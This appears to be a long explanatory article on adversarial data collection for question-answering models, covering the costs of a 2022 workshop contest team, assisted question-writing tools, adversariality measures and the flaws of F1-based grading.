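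Scores for recent models on AdversarialQA are also hard to find. Researchers now use the dataset for other purposes. *Revisiting NLI* (2025), for instance, compared automatic ways of grading answers by having several language models answer 120 of the dataset's questions and people judge the answers.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested open models from 2023 and 2024 on two older datasets. Llama 3.1 70B, a good open model from 2024, scored 76.9 F1 on Quoref, which tests coreference, and 50.8 on DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers and includes some dates. These scores understate the model's ability because F1 penalises correct answers that include extra words. A second language model, whose judgments had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, compared with 0.40 for F1, accepted 89.7% of the answers on Quoref and 83.3% on DROP. By that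 measure, Llama still got about one in ten coreference questions and one in six numerical questions wrong.

Distractors still worked on GPT-4, the best model of early 2024. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested it on 250 questions that required combining several facts. Adding four fake but plausible paragraphs lowered its F1 from 91.1 to 77.0. This test was harsher than the Longhorns' distractors, which left the passage unchanged. Simple word matching had become less of a problem by then. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models no longer seemed to have trouble with the tricks in PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

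The closest recent parallel to the Golden Globe question is the false-premise question, which *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) uses to test models in health, finance and law. It found that larger models tended to handle these questions more consistently. In long answers, the open model Qwen3-30B gave 0.80 fewer correct facts per question on health and 0.02 fewer on finance, but the overall effect was not statistically significant.

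The most detailed evidence concerns garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misread them at first. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers tend to think the man hunted the deer until they reach "ran", and when asked afterwards whether he did, they often still say yes. The researchers counted "no" as correct, although the sentence leaves the matter open. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% on the study's questions. People scored 37% on the questions that targeted the misreading, but they saw the sentence one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once. The human score is therefore not a fair baseline for a test like the 2022 contest, in which readers could take their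 time.

Later that year the same researchers tested 31 models on four kinds of garden path sentences and three other difficult structures. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5, when set to reason only briefly, answered 46.8% of the garden path questions correctly and 93.7% of the others. The others included sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", on which it scored 98%. When set to reason at length, GPT-5 gained 29 to 55 percentage points on each kind of garden path sentence and scored 88.9% across all seven structures.

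Some of the smallest models did worse with extra reasoning, and several mid-sized ones improved on some garden path sentences and declined on others. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced longer chains of reasoning for garden path sentences than for simpler versions, and tended to reason longest about the items that people found hardest.

Unlike these sentences, the Longhorns' Buddy Holly example has its confusing structure in the question and a passage that supplies the facts, which may make the right reading easier to recover. The models tested are at least a year old, and stronger ones have come out since. Even so, a leading model still had trouble in late 2025 with garden paths, which the contest model could often handle. The trouble came mainly when the leading model answered with little reasoning.

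## What each successful question cost the Explosion team

Fireworks, the team from Explosion and the University of Arizona, recorded how long its members worked and how often they succeeded. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Damian Romero Diaz, Magdalena Anioł and John Culnan compare the questions they wrote alone with the ones they wrote together.

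### Alone, in pairs and in threes

The team's three members planned to write about half of their 100 questions alone and half in live sessions. They ended up writing 49 alone, 37 in pairs and 14 all together. One member spoke English as a first language, and the other two had taken graduate degrees in it. The three lived in different time zones, so the groups changed from session to session.

Romero Diaz and his colleagues call this a quasi-experiment because who wrote which questions depended on their schedules. A difference between pairs and individuals could therefore come from who was present, which passages came up or how much practice the members had by then. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool.

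| Outcome | Alone | Pairs | Threes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fooled | 21 | 19 | 5 | 45 |
| Model not fooled | 22 | 13 | 8 | 43 |
| Model fooled, but the site missed it | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Site counted a success by mistake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 37 | 14 | 100 |

The site credited the team with 47 successes, two of which came from members highlighting an answer that didn't fit their question. The team counted 55, leaving out those two and adding ten the site missed.

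Pairs fooled the model on 51% of their questions, people working alone on 43%, and groups of three on 36%. The groups of three wrote only 14 questions, so their figure is especially uncertain.

### Twenty-six minutes or seventy-four

To measure cost, the team multiplied the length of each session by the number of people present, added up the results for each group size and divided by the number of successes:

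labour per success = sum of (session time × people present) / successes

Each question that fooled the model took about 26 person-minutes for someone working alone, 46 for a pair and 74 for a group of three. Person-minutes count every member's time, so a pair that fools the model twice in an hour has used 60 person-minutes per success. The paper describes the increase as almost linear and concludes that groups were less efficient.

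Most of the increase comes from multiplying elapsed time by group size, since elapsed time was nearly the same for all three.

| | Alone | Pairs | Threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-minutes per success | 25.6 | 46.3 | 73.7 |
| Clock minutes per success | 25.6 | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| Clock minutes per question | 11.0 | 11.9 | 8.8 |

Two people could expect about two successes between them if they each worked alone for 26 minutes, but only about one if they worked together. Group sessions were no slower than solo work, although the team had suspected that disagreements slowed them down. It remains unclear why a second or third person added so little.

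The last row suggests part of the answer for the groups of three, which submitted questions faster than individuals or pairs did but fooled the model less often. The members recall growing tired of unproductive sessions and sometimes taking a chance on a question they hadn't fully debated.

The paper also states that a pair was almost as efficient as one person and found the work more fun, which might prevent burnout. The efficiency claim is right for elapsed time, but an employer who pays by the hour would pay a pair 1.8 times as much as one person for each success.

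The team worked a total of 29 hours and 46 minutes to get its 45 undisputed successes, or about 40 minutes each. Counting the ten successes that the site missed would lower the average to about 32 minutes.

### Cheaper than crowdworkers, dearer than in 2020

The year before, crowdworkers had written questions to fool a model of the same design as the contest's. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports that these workers took about a minute per question, but only 1.86% of their questions fooled the model and passed a check by other people. Each confirmed success took 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes.

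Fireworks members working alone needed about a third of that time per success, although nobody had yet checked their successes. They would have been slower than the crowdworkers only if the contest's expert had rejected at least 15 of their 21 successes. If most of the successes were valid, specialists working alone would be cheaper per success even at twice the crowdworkers' hourly pay. At three times the pay, they would be cheaper only if almost every success were valid.

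The comparison favours Fireworks in some respects. Its members could skip any passage they thought hopeless, while the crowdworkers had to write five questions about each one. The crowdworkers also earned their basic pay whether or not they fooled the model. When software suggested questions and answers to the crowdworkers, their time per confirmed success fell to as little as 11 minutes, less than half the time the solo specialists needed.

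Successes had taken much less time when the models were weaker. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write up to five questions per task that fooled RoBERTa. A task took 686 seconds on average, so each success took at least 137 seconds before checking. Those workers beat the model about as often as Fireworks did (44% of attempts against 47% by the site's count), but a solo success in 2022 took up to 11 times as long.

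The contest model had been trained on the questions from *Beat the AI*, which probably explains some of the increase. Kiela and colleagues had predicted that costs would rise with each round as models became harder to fool. The error rate alone doesn't show whether costs are rising, because writers can maintain it by spending longer on each question.

### Practice, confidence and topic

The team seemed to learn over the solo sessions. With disputed questions excluded, the share that fooled the model rose from zero in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. The share for pairs stayed between 57% and 62%. For groups of three it fell from 50% to 33%, but they had only 13 undisputed questions in all, so the drop could be from two out of four to three out of nine.

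Practice could plausibly explain the solo improvement, but the paper doesn't identify who worked in each solo session, so a stronger writer may have taken over from a weaker one. Easier passages could also have had the same effect.

Each member also rated their confidence, from 0 to 3, that each of the 100 questions would fool the model. The team compared the ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two people ranked the questions. The correlations were weak to moderate, so the members had different ideas of what would work. The team saw this as a reason for long debates. The paper compares the ratings only with one another. Comparing them with the results, to see whether confident members were right, would have been more useful.

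The results by topic come from very small samples. The team fooled the model on 4 of 4 science questions, 5 of 7 on literature, 5 of 9 on music and 2 of 4 on technology. The team did worse on television and films (9 of 20), history (6 of 16), video games (5 of 14), sport (8 of 23) and comics (1 of 3). These figures count the ten missed successes as failures.

The members thought it helped to know a subject well. They also found it easier to write about the narrative passages typical of literature and music than about the lists and data common in sport, history, and television and films. Their success rate was 62.5% on literature and music and 39% on the other topics. The 95% interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 3 points in favour of the data-heavy topics to 50 points in favour of the narrative ones, so the team may be right, but 75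 questions are too few to show it.

### Advice to writers and toolmakers

The first of the team's five recommended strategies exploits the model's tendency to give short answers. For example, the team asked "What is the full location of the plot of this TV show?" and marked "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean" as the correct answer. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean".

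Whether this should count is debatable. The two answers share three words, so their F1 score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 9), or 50%, which is high enough for the site to credit the model. The DADC Workshop's rules allowed the team to object but also required the shortest correct answer. Only the word "full" makes the model's answer incomplete.

The second strategy is to change the register, for example by asking the question as a five-year-old would. The other three are to ask about the paragraph as a whole, about causes and effects that require common sense, and about people or things the passage mentions several times. Questions that asked for both a "what" and a "why" often worked, as did those that drew on separate parts of the passage.

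The model was good at finding dates, names and short phrases. It also tended to answer correctly when a question used synonyms for the passage's key words or copied its sentence structure. Longhorns exploited a similar tendency by copying words near a wrong answer into their questions. Neither team's paper gives success rates for individual strategies.

The team recommends that organisers hold practice rounds, keep a running list of strategies, and use experts for technical passages and crowdworkers for general ones. It also suggests that people write questions alone and then meet to rank and improve them. This approach fits the time figures better than writing every question together, but the team doesn't report testing it.

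The team has four proposals for the software:

- a naturalness score, to encourage questions that people might really ask;
- a language model to replace or assist the word-overlap rule;
- charts of the training data, so that writers can aim at kinds of question the model has rarely seen;
- a place to store strategies along with how often each one works.

The last would have supplied the success rates missing from both papers. Using the charts could lower the naturalness score, since some kinds of question are rare in the training data because people rarely ask them.

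### What a hundred questions can separate

Longhorns reported an error rate of 62%, against 47% for Fireworks by the site's count. In percentage points, a 95% interval for the gap is:

15 ± 1.96 × √(47 × 53 / 100 + 62 × 38 / 100) = 15 ± 13.6

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula does not account for correlation between questions about the same passage. If each team wrote three questions per passage and the outcomes within a passage had a correlation of just 0.1, the variance would be 20% larger and the range would reach zero.

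With Fireworks' own count of 55%, the gap shrinks to 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21. Each team would need to write about 380 questions for the interval around a gap of that size to exclude zero. This comparison slightly favors Fireworks, since the site may have missed some of Longhorns' successes too.

This gap is the main evidence that Longhorns' more systematic method worked better, and it is weak even before the expert's check.

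### Are unnatural questions a fair target?

Fireworks ended the contest doubtful about the method. Its members found the model extremely hard to fool and often resorted to convoluted grammar. Some of their questions broke rules that English speakers follow without thinking, such as the one that rules out "What did you meet the man who wrote?" They expected datasets of this kind to be "doomed to be eventually skewed towards long and unnatural examples".

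The team gave one of their own questions as an example. It is 29 words long and begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". The 11-word question "What did Buffy know about the person she died to save?" means much the same thing.

Kovatchev and colleagues, of the Longhorns team, answered this kind of objection in the same proceedings. They agree that their successful questions are unusual, since people normally avoid difficult constructions and ask about what is relevant. But they consider such questions "a fair target for improving systems", because people can also say and understand surprising things. They add that some questions seem odd only to someone looking at the passage, and that a person talking to an automated assistant might well ask where X was at time Y.

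So far, the evidence on question length doesn't support Fireworks' prediction. *Beat the AI* reports an average question length of 10.3 words in SQuAD, 9.8 in the sets written against BiDAF and BERT, and 10.0 in the set written against RoBERTa, although lengths varied more in the sets written against a model. But those models had trained only on SQuAD, and writers may need longer questions to fool a model that has also trained on adversarial ones. Longhorns, who faced such a model, fooled it with the nine-word question about the Opry and with a 34-word one about Boeing aircraft.

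There is better evidence that adversarial questions move away from what people ordinarily ask. Bartolo and colleagues tested models on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. BERT scored 68.2 F1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. After training on the same number of adversarial questions, it scored 69.8 with those written to fool BiDAF, 65.7 with those for BERT and 62.4 with those for RoBERTa. Such a drift would explain why scores fell as the adversary model got stronger.

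The drift may be small, though. RoBERTa scored 62.8 on the Google searches after training on SQuAD and 61.6 after training on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, a difference well within the variation between training runs. SQuAD's questions aren't perfectly natural either, because their writers also had the passage in front of them. In their randomised study, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually lowered scores on a varied set of other datasets, which gives Fireworks' worry some further support.

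Longhorns' point about assistants works well for the Opry question, since a person could ask where the show was on a certain date without having seen the passage. It works less well for the question about belts of dust, which repeats the passage's description of the wrong belt, because a person who hadn't read the passage would have no reason to copy its phrases. It also works less well for the Buddy Holly question, whose last word changes its meaning, because a person who just wanted an answer would probably choose clearer grammar.

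Similarly, the flexibility of language is a good reason to want a model that can handle odd questions, but it doesn't determine how much those questions should count in a test. If one user in 10,000 asks a question like the one about Buffy, a test made up of such questions will greatly exaggerate how often the model fails. Sam Bowman makes this objection to using adversarial data as a benchmark in his abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings, warning that the mix of difficulties may be "unrepresentative of the intended task".

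Writers can also produce less artificial examples if they start from real text. For Dynabench's sentiment task, Kiela and colleagues asked some workers to edit a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model and others to write a sentence from scratch. The edited sentences used more varied language. A question-answering contest could similarly ask writers to edit real search queries.

Rewording a successful question in plain English would help show why the model failed. If the model also fails on the short version of the Buffy question, it has trouble with the passage rather than the odd wording. If it answers the short version correctly, the team has found a weakness in handling convoluted English. People should answer both versions too, because if they can't follow the original, failing on it isn't a fault in the model.

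## Expert writers, incentives and model assistants

After the contest, Fireworks asked for better tools for writers. Several research groups had already built such tools. Two of the workshop's invited speakers, Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland and Sherry Tongshuang Wu of Carnegie Mellon University, talked about theirs, and Max Bartolo, one of the workshop's chairs, had led a large trial of another.

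Boyd-Graber discussed experienced writers and how to motivate them. In his abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings, he mentions incentives to use the software and to write interesting questions that people can answer but that are hard for a computer. His two examples were a tool for quiz writers and a fact-checking game.

### Showing quiz writers what gives the answer away

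In Quizbowl, a quiz for school and university teams, players can interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. Each question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hardest to easiest. One about *Madama Butterfly* opens with the aria "Un Bel Di" and mentions Puccini only at the end. This order works for people, but a simple program can answer as soon as it reaches the name of the aria.

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) built an interface that shows writers which clues a computer will recognise. The writer chooses an answer and types a question for it. Meanwhile, the screen shows the model's top five guesses, highlights the words that influenced them most, and marks where in the question the model first gets the answer right. The writer tries to make the model fail or to delay its correct answer. Writers who give up can still submit the question.

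Writers worked against one of two models. The first was a retrieval system, which looks for stored text that matches the question, and the interface highlighted the matching words. The second was a small neural network. For this one, the software estimated how much the model's confidence would drop if a word were removed:

importance of a word = (∂f/∂v) · v

Here v is the list of numbers that represents the word, and f is the model's score for its answer.

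The paper follows a writer who has chosen Johannes Brahms as the answer. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer pieces that became the basis for *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model answers correctly, and the writer sees that Pohl's name is in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model's guess changes to Chopin. Later the title of the piece gives the answer away, so the writer puts the title in German.

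In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. The researchers awarded prizes for questions used in live matches between people and computers.

Quizbowl players correctly answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 of these questions, compared with 84.2% of 60 standard championship questions. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also interrupted the new questions significantly earlier. The new questions were much harder for computers. A neural network that the writers had never worked against scored 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on the first round of new ones. In 2017, the best Quizbowl system beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it later lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions from the new set.

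The study had no group of experts writing without the interface, so it can't show how much of this success came from the software. In interviews, several writers said the software was most useful for identifying overused clues. One writer had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna. About a quarter of the questions also contained clues that were new to the models, so some of the difficulty came from missing knowledge.

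### A game that rewards claims people can check

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) turned fact-checking into a game and recruited Google employees to play it. Each player gets a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim that might fool other players, and highlights the evidence. As the player writes, the game shows which sentences a retrieval system would select and which words led to them, so the player can reword the claim.

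Other players, the voters, then see two claims and have to pick the false one. A voter starts with 120 points and loses one for each second and 30 for each piece of evidence requested. If the voter is right, the voter keeps the remaining points and the author gets the lost ones. For example, a voter who picks correctly after 20 seconds and two pieces of evidence gets 40 points, and the author gets 80. If the voter is wrong, neither of them gets anything.

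The last rule gave authors a reason to avoid ambiguous or impossible claims, whereas the 2022 contest relied on an expert to reject such questions afterwards. Authors in the game also earned points when voters liked their claims, which encouraged them to write interesting ones.

The game produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. Voters chose wrongly 20.4% of the time. After training on the claims, BERT judged 78.1% of them correctly when given the right evidence and 64.2% when given passages from a retrieval system. With the right evidence, it scored 93.3% on FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset written by crowdworkers. The voters' results aren't directly comparable with BERT's, because voters knew that exactly one of their two claims was false, while BERT judged each claim alone.

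The correct answer was also harder to guess from a claim's wording alone. A model given the claims without any evidence was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% on FEVER.

Some bad claims still got through. Among 50 claims that fooled both people and models, the researchers found two with the wrong label and two that lacked necessary evidence. They accepted the claim that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin, because he had married his cousin. But a cousin's child is a first cousin once removed, so players who called the claim false had good reason to.

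### Why Boyd-Graber favours retrieval

Both tools show writers what a retrieval system finds. Boyd-Graber argues in his abstract that, for questions that depend on knowledge, this brings out diverse information, uses writers' expertise and spares them frustration.

The Quizbowl results give this some support. Questions written against the retrieval system also fooled the neural networks, but questions written against the neural network had little effect on the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because the retrieval system depended on specific words and the neural network was more sensitive to phrasing. To beat the retrieval system, writers had to avoid familiar names, which made the questions harder for every model.

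Retrieval also gives writers feedback they can act on, because they can see which text led to the answer. The paper describes one writer who repeatedly changed the words highlighted for the neural network, failed to fool it and gave up.

The neural network was small and predates large-scale pretraining, so the comparison may not hold for later models. The argument is also weaker for tasks like the one in the 2022 contest, where the model is given the passage containing the answer.

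### Software that suggests questions

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues gave crowdworkers a generative annotation assistant, a language model that suggested questions. The worker highlighted an answer in a passage, and the assistant suggested a question to match. The worker could accept, edit or reject the question, or ask for another.

The researchers compared twenty ways of collecting data and randomly assigned workers to them:

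- two without an assistant, one for ordinary questions and one for adversarial questions;
- three with an assistant for ordinary questions;
- nine with an assistant for adversarial questions;
- six in which the assistant also suggested the answer.

The versions differed in the assistant's training questions (SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both) and in the order of its suggestions. The assistant could first suggest the questions it rated most likely, those on which the question-answering model did worst, or those on which that model was least confident. For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 validated examples and used them to train a new ELECTRA-Large model.

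The table shows five of the settings. The assistant in the third row was trained on SQuAD. The assistants in the last two rows were trained on AdversarialQA and also suggested answers. MRQA is a collection of twelve question-answering datasets.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Validated error rate | F1 on questions written against BERT | F1 on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 28.3 | 52.0 |
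| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary, hardest suggestions first | 55.6 | 4.02% | 26.1 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, likeliest suggestions first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, hardest suggestions first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 36.2 | 55.2 |

The paper's two headline results come from different settings. The fastest adversarial setting cut the time per question by 37%, while others raised the fooling rate more than fivefold. The setting in the last row came close to both, raising the rate fivefold and cutting the time by 28%.

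Suggested answers were important for speed, because without them most of the assistants for adversarial writing saved little or no time, and several slowed people down. Suggested answers also made the job more like checking someone else's work. When the hardest suggestions came first, the software had already found questions the model did badly on, and the worker had to decide whether they were valid or could be repaired.

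A higher fooling rate did not always mean better training data. The workers in the third row weren't trying to fool the model, but their questions fooled it more than twice as often as those of unassisted adversarial writers. A model trained on these workers' questions still scored eight points lower on the questions written against BERT.

All six settings with an assistant trained on AdversarialQA did beat unassisted adversarial writing on that test, by up to 6.1 points on the questions written against BERT and up to 3.8 on those written against RoBERTa. But these test questions also come from AdversarialQA, so the assistants had learned to write questions in the same style. On MRQA, which covers a wider range, every assisted setting did worse than unassisted adversarial writing.

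Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set nearly closed that gap. The fastest setting then scored 59.7 on MRQA, against 60.1 for unassisted adversarial writing, and still led 43.4 to 34.1 on the questions written against BERT. For someone who can mix in ordinary data, the assistant saves a lot of time and lowers the MRQA score only slightly.

### Helping writers or correcting their habits

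Wu's talk was about counterfactuals, small changes to an existing text that show what affects a model's answer. Her abstract in the Association for Computational Linguistics proceedings describes two roles for a model that helps people write them. The model can serve the writer's goal, which requires that the writer can control it, or it can counter the writer's bias, which requires careful ranking of its suggestions.

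Polyjuice, one of the three systems she discussed, can illustrate both roles. A writer who wants to test negation can ask the program for a negation and mark where it should go. The program can also help counter people's habits. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone asked to reverse the meaning of "It is great for kids", who might write "not great" but overlook "great for no one". The program can generate many changes, and a selection rule then picks the ones least like those already chosen.

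Labelling these suggestions took crowdworkers about 70% less effort than writing their own. The edited examples exposed weaknesses about as well as sets that researchers wrote by hand. On NLI, for instance, a model scored 91.6% on the original examples and 72.3% on edited versions with a different correct answer.

In a pilot study, training on randomly changed NLI examples seemed to help no more than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The team got better results when a person chose which patterns the program should change, such as prepositions. For example, the program changed "His surfboard is beneath him" to "His surfboard is next to him".

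### Rewarding questions that people can answer

None of these tools guarantees that a question is harder for models than for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2025) proposes a measure of this called AdvScore. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates each participant's skill and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance of a correct answer = σ(γ × (skill − difficulty))

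The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The value γ describes how sharply the question separates stronger participants from weaker ones. The score for a question is then:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The most important part is μ, a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. A positive score means the question favours people. The bonus κ rises from 0 towards 1 as γ increases, and the penalty δ measures how much expert humans vary in their chances of success.

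The penalty is meant to catch ambiguous questions, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. But skill hardly affects who answers this question correctly, so γ is close to zero and everyone's estimated chance is about 50%. The experts' chances hardly vary, so δ is close to zero too. The question still gets a low score, but only because μ is also close to zero. Even at its maximum of 0.5, δ would lower a score by only a third.

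The team also used AdvScore as an incentive. Five expert trivia writers produced 399 questions with live feedback from retrieval and question-answering models, and the three whose sets scored highest won $500, $250 and $100. An editor and expert players then removed unsuitable questions, leaving 182 in a dataset called AdvQA. One question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of "BRICS". People answered "Putin", but GPT-4 named the country, "Russia", instead of its president.

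AdvQA scored 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* and −0.07 for the claims from *Fool Me Twice*. The Quizbowl questions had the highest score in 2020 but lost much of their advantage as models improved. The claims have favoured models since 2022.

The comparison favors AdvQA. Its questions were the newest, its writers were competing for prizes based on the same score, and different groups of people answered each dataset. The newest models tested are from 2024, so AdvQA may also have lost its advantage since then.

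*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used adversarial design to study how people and AI cooperate on quiz questions. Some questions favour the AI, to test whether people rely on it enough, and others favour people, to test whether they know when to doubt the AI.

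## Deciding whether the model was really wrong

On 30 April 2022, two days before the contest's official round opened, Fireworks complained to the organisers about the scoring. Dynabench counted the model as right whenever the word-overlap F1 between its answer and the writer's was above 40%. In *Task 1 false positives*, Romero (2022) gave two examples of answers that passed this test but that his team was sure were wrong.

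One passage mentions plans for a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The team asked what the producer Eric Fellner was working on, and the model gave the title of the original film. SQuAD's standard scoring ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If Dynabench did the same, the team's answer counted as six words, including all four of the model's, so F1 was 2 × 4 / (4 + 6), or 80%.

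The other passage gives the opening hours of a walkway. Cyclists may use it on weekdays from 5:00 am to 3:30 pm, and at weekends it is for pedestrians only. When asked when it was open to pedestrians only, the model gave the hours when cyclists may also use it. The model's five-word answer and the team's ten-word answer have four words in common ("5:00", "am", "to" and "pm"), so F1 was 2 × 4 / (5 + 10), or 53%.

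The table adds two answers from the official round, scored in the same way.

| Question about | Model's answer | Writers' answer | F1 | Model credited under the 40% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A producer's work | Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy | a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" | 80% | Yes |
| Walkway hours | 5:00 am to 3:30 pm | 5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST | 53% | Yes |
| Setting of a TV show | South Pacific Ocean | A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean | 60% | Yes |
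| Nine composers | Ravel, Roussel, and Satie | Everything from "Ravel" to "Bartók" | 33% | No |

Counting "a" and "the" as words would lower some of the scores, but it would not change who wins.

The model's answers about the TV show and the composers are both incomplete, and only their length relative to the writers' answers separates them. If the model gives m words of a correct answer that is n words long, then

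F1 = 2m / (m + n), which is above 40% only if n < 4m

An incomplete answer therefore counts as right unless the full answer is at least four times as long.

A higher threshold would catch the walkway error but not the film error. "New York" also scores 80% against "New York City", so no threshold can accept that answer and reject *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* when the correct answer is its sequel. Word overlap weights every word equally, but "sequel" matters much more here than "City".

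Romero wrote again on 5 May, after the team ran into two more such cases that day. Max Bartolo replied within 40 minutes, agreeing that the model had been wrong in both examples and asking the team to mark such cases with the word MODELFOOLED. He also promised to update the instructions the next day and look into changing the threshold. The MODELFOOLED instruction went into the rules, but there is no sign that the threshold changed. Changing it mid-contest would have meant scoring entries under two different rules.

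Both examples have faults, at least as Romero worded them. In the passage about the film, Fellner only tells reporters that another producer, Tim Bevan, is working on the sequel. The walkway is also reserved for pedestrians on weekdays after 3:30 pm, but the team's answer covers only the weekend. Romero said he had paraphrased the questions, so the originals may have been sound. Still, Bartolo accepted both as valid. Someone who sees that a model's answer is wrong can easily miss a fault in the question.

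### How the rule changed the questions

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* reports that incomplete answers were so common that Fireworks adopted a strategy of asking for "full" answers. The paper attributes the model's tendency to give short answers to training with the F1 metric. But developers normally train extractive models to predict where an answer starts and ends, so the short answers in the training data are a more likely cause.

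Longhorns had the opposite problem with their question about belts of dust, where a longer marked answer would have given the model credit. A writer who understands the rule marks as few words as possible when the likely wrong answer resembles the right one, and as many as possible when the model is likely to give only part of the answer. The contest discourages marking long answers by requiring writers to mark the shortest correct span.

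The threshold can also hide some types of error. If the correct answer is "50 AU" and the model answers "20 AU", half the words match, so F1 is 50% and the answer counts as correct. A date with the right day and month but the wrong year scores 67%. If a project keeps only the questions that count as fooling the model, questions that expose these errors may never enter the dataset. Writers who know about the problem can avoid it by marking only the number or the year as the answer.

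The site missed ten successes, or 18% of Fireworks' own total, and wrongly credited only two. The rule's errors mostly favoured the model, at least for this team.

Automatic grading can also mark correct answers wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The grading program gave the model zero, although the official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

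The physics results give some support to Fireworks' idea of grading with a language model. Grading errors were the main problem on the two tests that relied on fixed rules. On a third test, whose grader included a language model, grading errors explained only 3 of the 22 cases the physicists examined. Another 18 came from faults in the test itself, such as a wrong official answer, which a grader can't correct if it works by comparing answers with the official one.

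Fireworks proposed that the site treat an expert writer's answer as correct, subject to a later check. This would have fixed the ten missed successes, but it would also have given more weight to the judgement of people trying to win a contest.

### Asking people to check the official answers

Another solution is to show people the model's answer and ask whether it is acceptable. Ding, Botzer and Weninger tried this on entity linking in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2022), a paper presented at the same workshop. An entity linking system finds the names in a text and links each one to the right entry in a reference work, here Wikipedia. Researchers usually count a link as correct only if it exactly matches one that a person made earlier.

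The team took eight standard datasets and ran two systems on them, E2E from 2018 and REL from 2020. They treated the official labels as the output of a third system. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the links from one source in one document and could verify each link, replace it with a better one or remove it. They could not add missing links. Each batch of 20 tasks included a control task, and the team kept only the work of people who passed it. The study cost $6,520 and produced 167,432 judgements.

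Both systems did far better under this check than under exact matching. Workers accepted the systems' links about as often as the official ones, and in many cases more often. E2E consistently had a higher acceptance rate than the official labels. The margins were small enough that the chart of acceptance rates covers only 80% to 100% to make them visible.

The official labels also omitted between 10% and 70% of the links that workers accepted, depending on the dataset. Ding and colleagues suggest that human annotators may be unmotivated or inattentive. But the ACE2004 dataset has 257 official links for its 57 documents, while E2E produced 1,355 for the same documents and REL produced 1,675. Differences that large suggest that some of the omissions may reflect a decision to label only some names.

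The acceptance rates are probably too high, because a tired worker can approve a plausible link without looking for a better one. This affects official and predicted links alike, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the rates. But only one worker judged each source's links in each document, and Ding and colleagues report substantial disagreement about what was good enough.

By contrast, the checkers answered AdversarialQA's test questions themselves. Their agreement with the writer shows that a reader can arrive at the writer's answer, but the model's answer may also be right. If a question has two good answers and the model gives the one the writer didn't choose, the question can pass the check and still count as a model error.

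### Why disagreements collect wrong answers

Any method that keeps the questions on which a model disagrees with the answer key will also collect mistakes in the key. Suppose people write 1,000 questions and record the wrong answer for 50 of them. A model that is right 90% of the time will miss about 95 of the other 950. It will also disagree with nearly all of the 50 wrong answers, whether it gets the question right or makes a different mistake. The method then keeps about 145 questions, and the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to about 34%.

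The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Model's accuracy | Real model errors | Wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

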